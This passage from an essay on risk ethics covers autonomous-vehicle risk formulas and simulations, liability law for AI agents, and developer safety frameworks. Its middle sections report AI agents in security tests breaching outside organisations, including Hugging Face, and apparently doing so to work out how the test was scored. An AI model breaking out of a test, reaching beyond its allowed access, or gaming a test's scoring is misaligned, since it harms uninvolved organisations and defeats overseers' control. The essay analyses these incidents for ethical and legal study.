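- *J*<sub>M</sub> is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power γ;
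- *J*<sub>R</sub> is a deduction for risks to people who are responsible for the danger, such as a cyclist who breaks a traffic rule.

The formula therefore combines expected value, ex ante equality and maximin. If a car overtaking a cyclist passes close to her, its passenger has a risk of 0.001 and she has a risk of 0.003. If it leaves more room, it moves nearer to oncoming traffic, and both have a risk of 0.0025. The close path has the lower average risk, 0.002 against 0.0025, but the two people's risks differ by 0.002. Adding the average and the difference with equal weights, and leaving out maximin, gives a penalty of 0.004 for the close path and 0.0025 for the wide one, so the car leaves more room.

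Changing the power γ can reverse this choice. Suppose the greatest possible harm is 0.4 on the close path and 0.5 on the wide one, because of the danger of a head-on crash. If γ is 1, the wide path rates about 0.1 worse than the close one, however unlikely a head-on crash is. If γ is 10, the greatest harms add only about 0.0001 and 0.001, so the car still takes the wide path. An engineer who sets γ is making a moral choice that few passengers or cyclists will ever hear about.

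The software also has a maximum acceptable risk and normally rejects paths above it. If every available path is above the limit or otherwise fails, the software considers only risk, not comfort or speed. Unlike an absolute threshold, this rule still gives guidance when every path is too dangerous.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which considers only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights for the principles. Among the hundred highest risks, the ethical planner greatly reduced the danger to pedestrians and cyclists while adding little risk for the car's occupants. The results for simulated accidents were less clear, since the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the car. The researchers attribute this partly to the small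 number of accidents.

The researchers did not test the deduction for responsibility, because the simulated road users could not react to the car. This deduction is the part of the formula closest to Hansson's concern with agency, and also the hardest to apply. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker, and the car cannot distinguish the two. The researchers leave the weights and the maximum risk to public agreement. In 2023, their university, TUM in Munich, planned to test the software on real roads with a research vehicle.

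Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the terms for average risk, equality and worst harm to train a driving system by trial and error on traffic recorded in six American cities. They report that the system reduced ethical risk compared with other methods. The training rewards good driving and separately limits expected risk. Arriving earns 25 points, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15. If these were the only rewards, a trip with a 60 per cent chance of hitting someone would still score better on average than never arriving, so preventing such trips depends mostly on the limit on risk.

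Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. A car passing through another driver's blind spot may have an exact planned path, but the other driver doesn't know it, so the risk is greater on her evidence. They simulated 683 scenarios with a planner that also estimates the risk from each road user's perspective. Compared with a planner that used only the car's perspective, this one increased the car's own risk by 7 to 9 per cent and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8 to 22 per cent. Using only the others' perspectives gave the worst overall result, because the car then took on too much risk. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers did not respond to the car, so the figures may not hold in real traffic.

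### Tests that reached outsiders

Developers can also impose risks before release. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. None of these organisations had agreed to take part.

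Developers run such tests to find dangerous abilities before the public encounters them, so the tests may well prevent more harm than they cause. But a stranger who breaks into a company's network commits a crime even if he reports every weakness he finds to the company, while a consultant who does so at the company's request is providing a service. Likewise, a developer does not have the owner's permission just because its tests are expected to reduce harm overall.

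Any earlier test with the same weakness would have exposed outsiders to a similar danger, even if nothing escaped. This is an ordinary case of pure risk. The developer has a practical reason to review tests that went well, since a safe result may have been luck.

### Liability without intentions

If an employee had carried out these intrusions, a court would ask what he wanted and what he knew. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that its main aim seemed to be working out how the test was scored. This sounds like a purpose, but it is unclear whether an AI agent can have one in the sense the *Model Penal Code* requires.

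In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that present AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape liability by using a program to do what would be illegal for an employee. They propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what the law requires, regardless of anyone's state of mind. They add that the people who design, deploy and use AI should be held responsible.

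The question is then what people knew and could have foreseen. A developer that knows its agents might escape a test and runs it without adequate barriers may be reckless, while one that didn't know but should have is negligent. After companies publish reports of such escapes, their competitors can hardly call the next one unforeseeable, even if it happens by a new method.

The grade of knowledge is harder to apply when a system has many users. Suppose a hundred million people use a system, and each has an independent 1 in 10 million chance of dying because of a fault in it. The developer can expect ten deaths and be more than 99.99 per cent sure of at least one. This fits a literal reading of the Code's definition of knowledge, because a death is practically certain. But every large car manufacturer could make the same prediction about its cars. Much like Thoma's designer, a court therefore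 has to decide whether to assess one use or the whole release. It also has to decide whether the risk was justified.

Other lawyers want to treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when to do so, drawing on experiments in which agents persisted in their goals and formed new strategies. It applies the list to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay separate whether an AI system is a legal person from who should be legally responsible for what it does. A court could then treat a system's conduct as intentional and hold its developer or user responsible without giving the system any rights.

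Shruti Rajagopalan also thinks legal personhood is the wrong focus. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers can be legal persons because human officeholders act for them, and the law can find, question, prosecute and replace those people. An AI agent may act with no identifiable human in that position, and declaring the agent a legal person would not provide one.

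*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes acting earlier, by designing agents to obey the laws that bind humans. This could have prevented the intrusions, whoever was to blame for them. It is less useful where the law permits reasonable risks, because the agent then needs some way to judge what is reasonable.

### What developers count as acceptable

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns *severe harm*, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before OpenAI deploys a model with a "High" capability that could contribute to such harm, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The framework does not specify how low the probability of harm must be. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face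 attack.

The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. It does not fix a maximum chance of disaster. Developers must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and allow a margin for error. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

These rules resemble the societal limits that safety regulators set for industrial accidents, except that most of their thresholds are levels of capability instead of accident frequencies. No benefit can outweigh the rules, so a developer who followed them would presumably not release the system in the invented example, even though it gives every person a better prospect. The rules are also aimed at large disasters. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred separate deaths a year, the harm would fall well below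 OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and preventing it would take other rules or the threat of lawsuits. Neither document requires the consent of the people at risk before release.

Competition weakens the constraints. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A consequentialist can defend both provisions, because a pause achieves little if someone else creates the same danger. A defender of agent-centred constraints will answer that a company must not endanger people merely because its rival already does. If two developers rely on such provisions, each can cite the other's release to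 justify its own.
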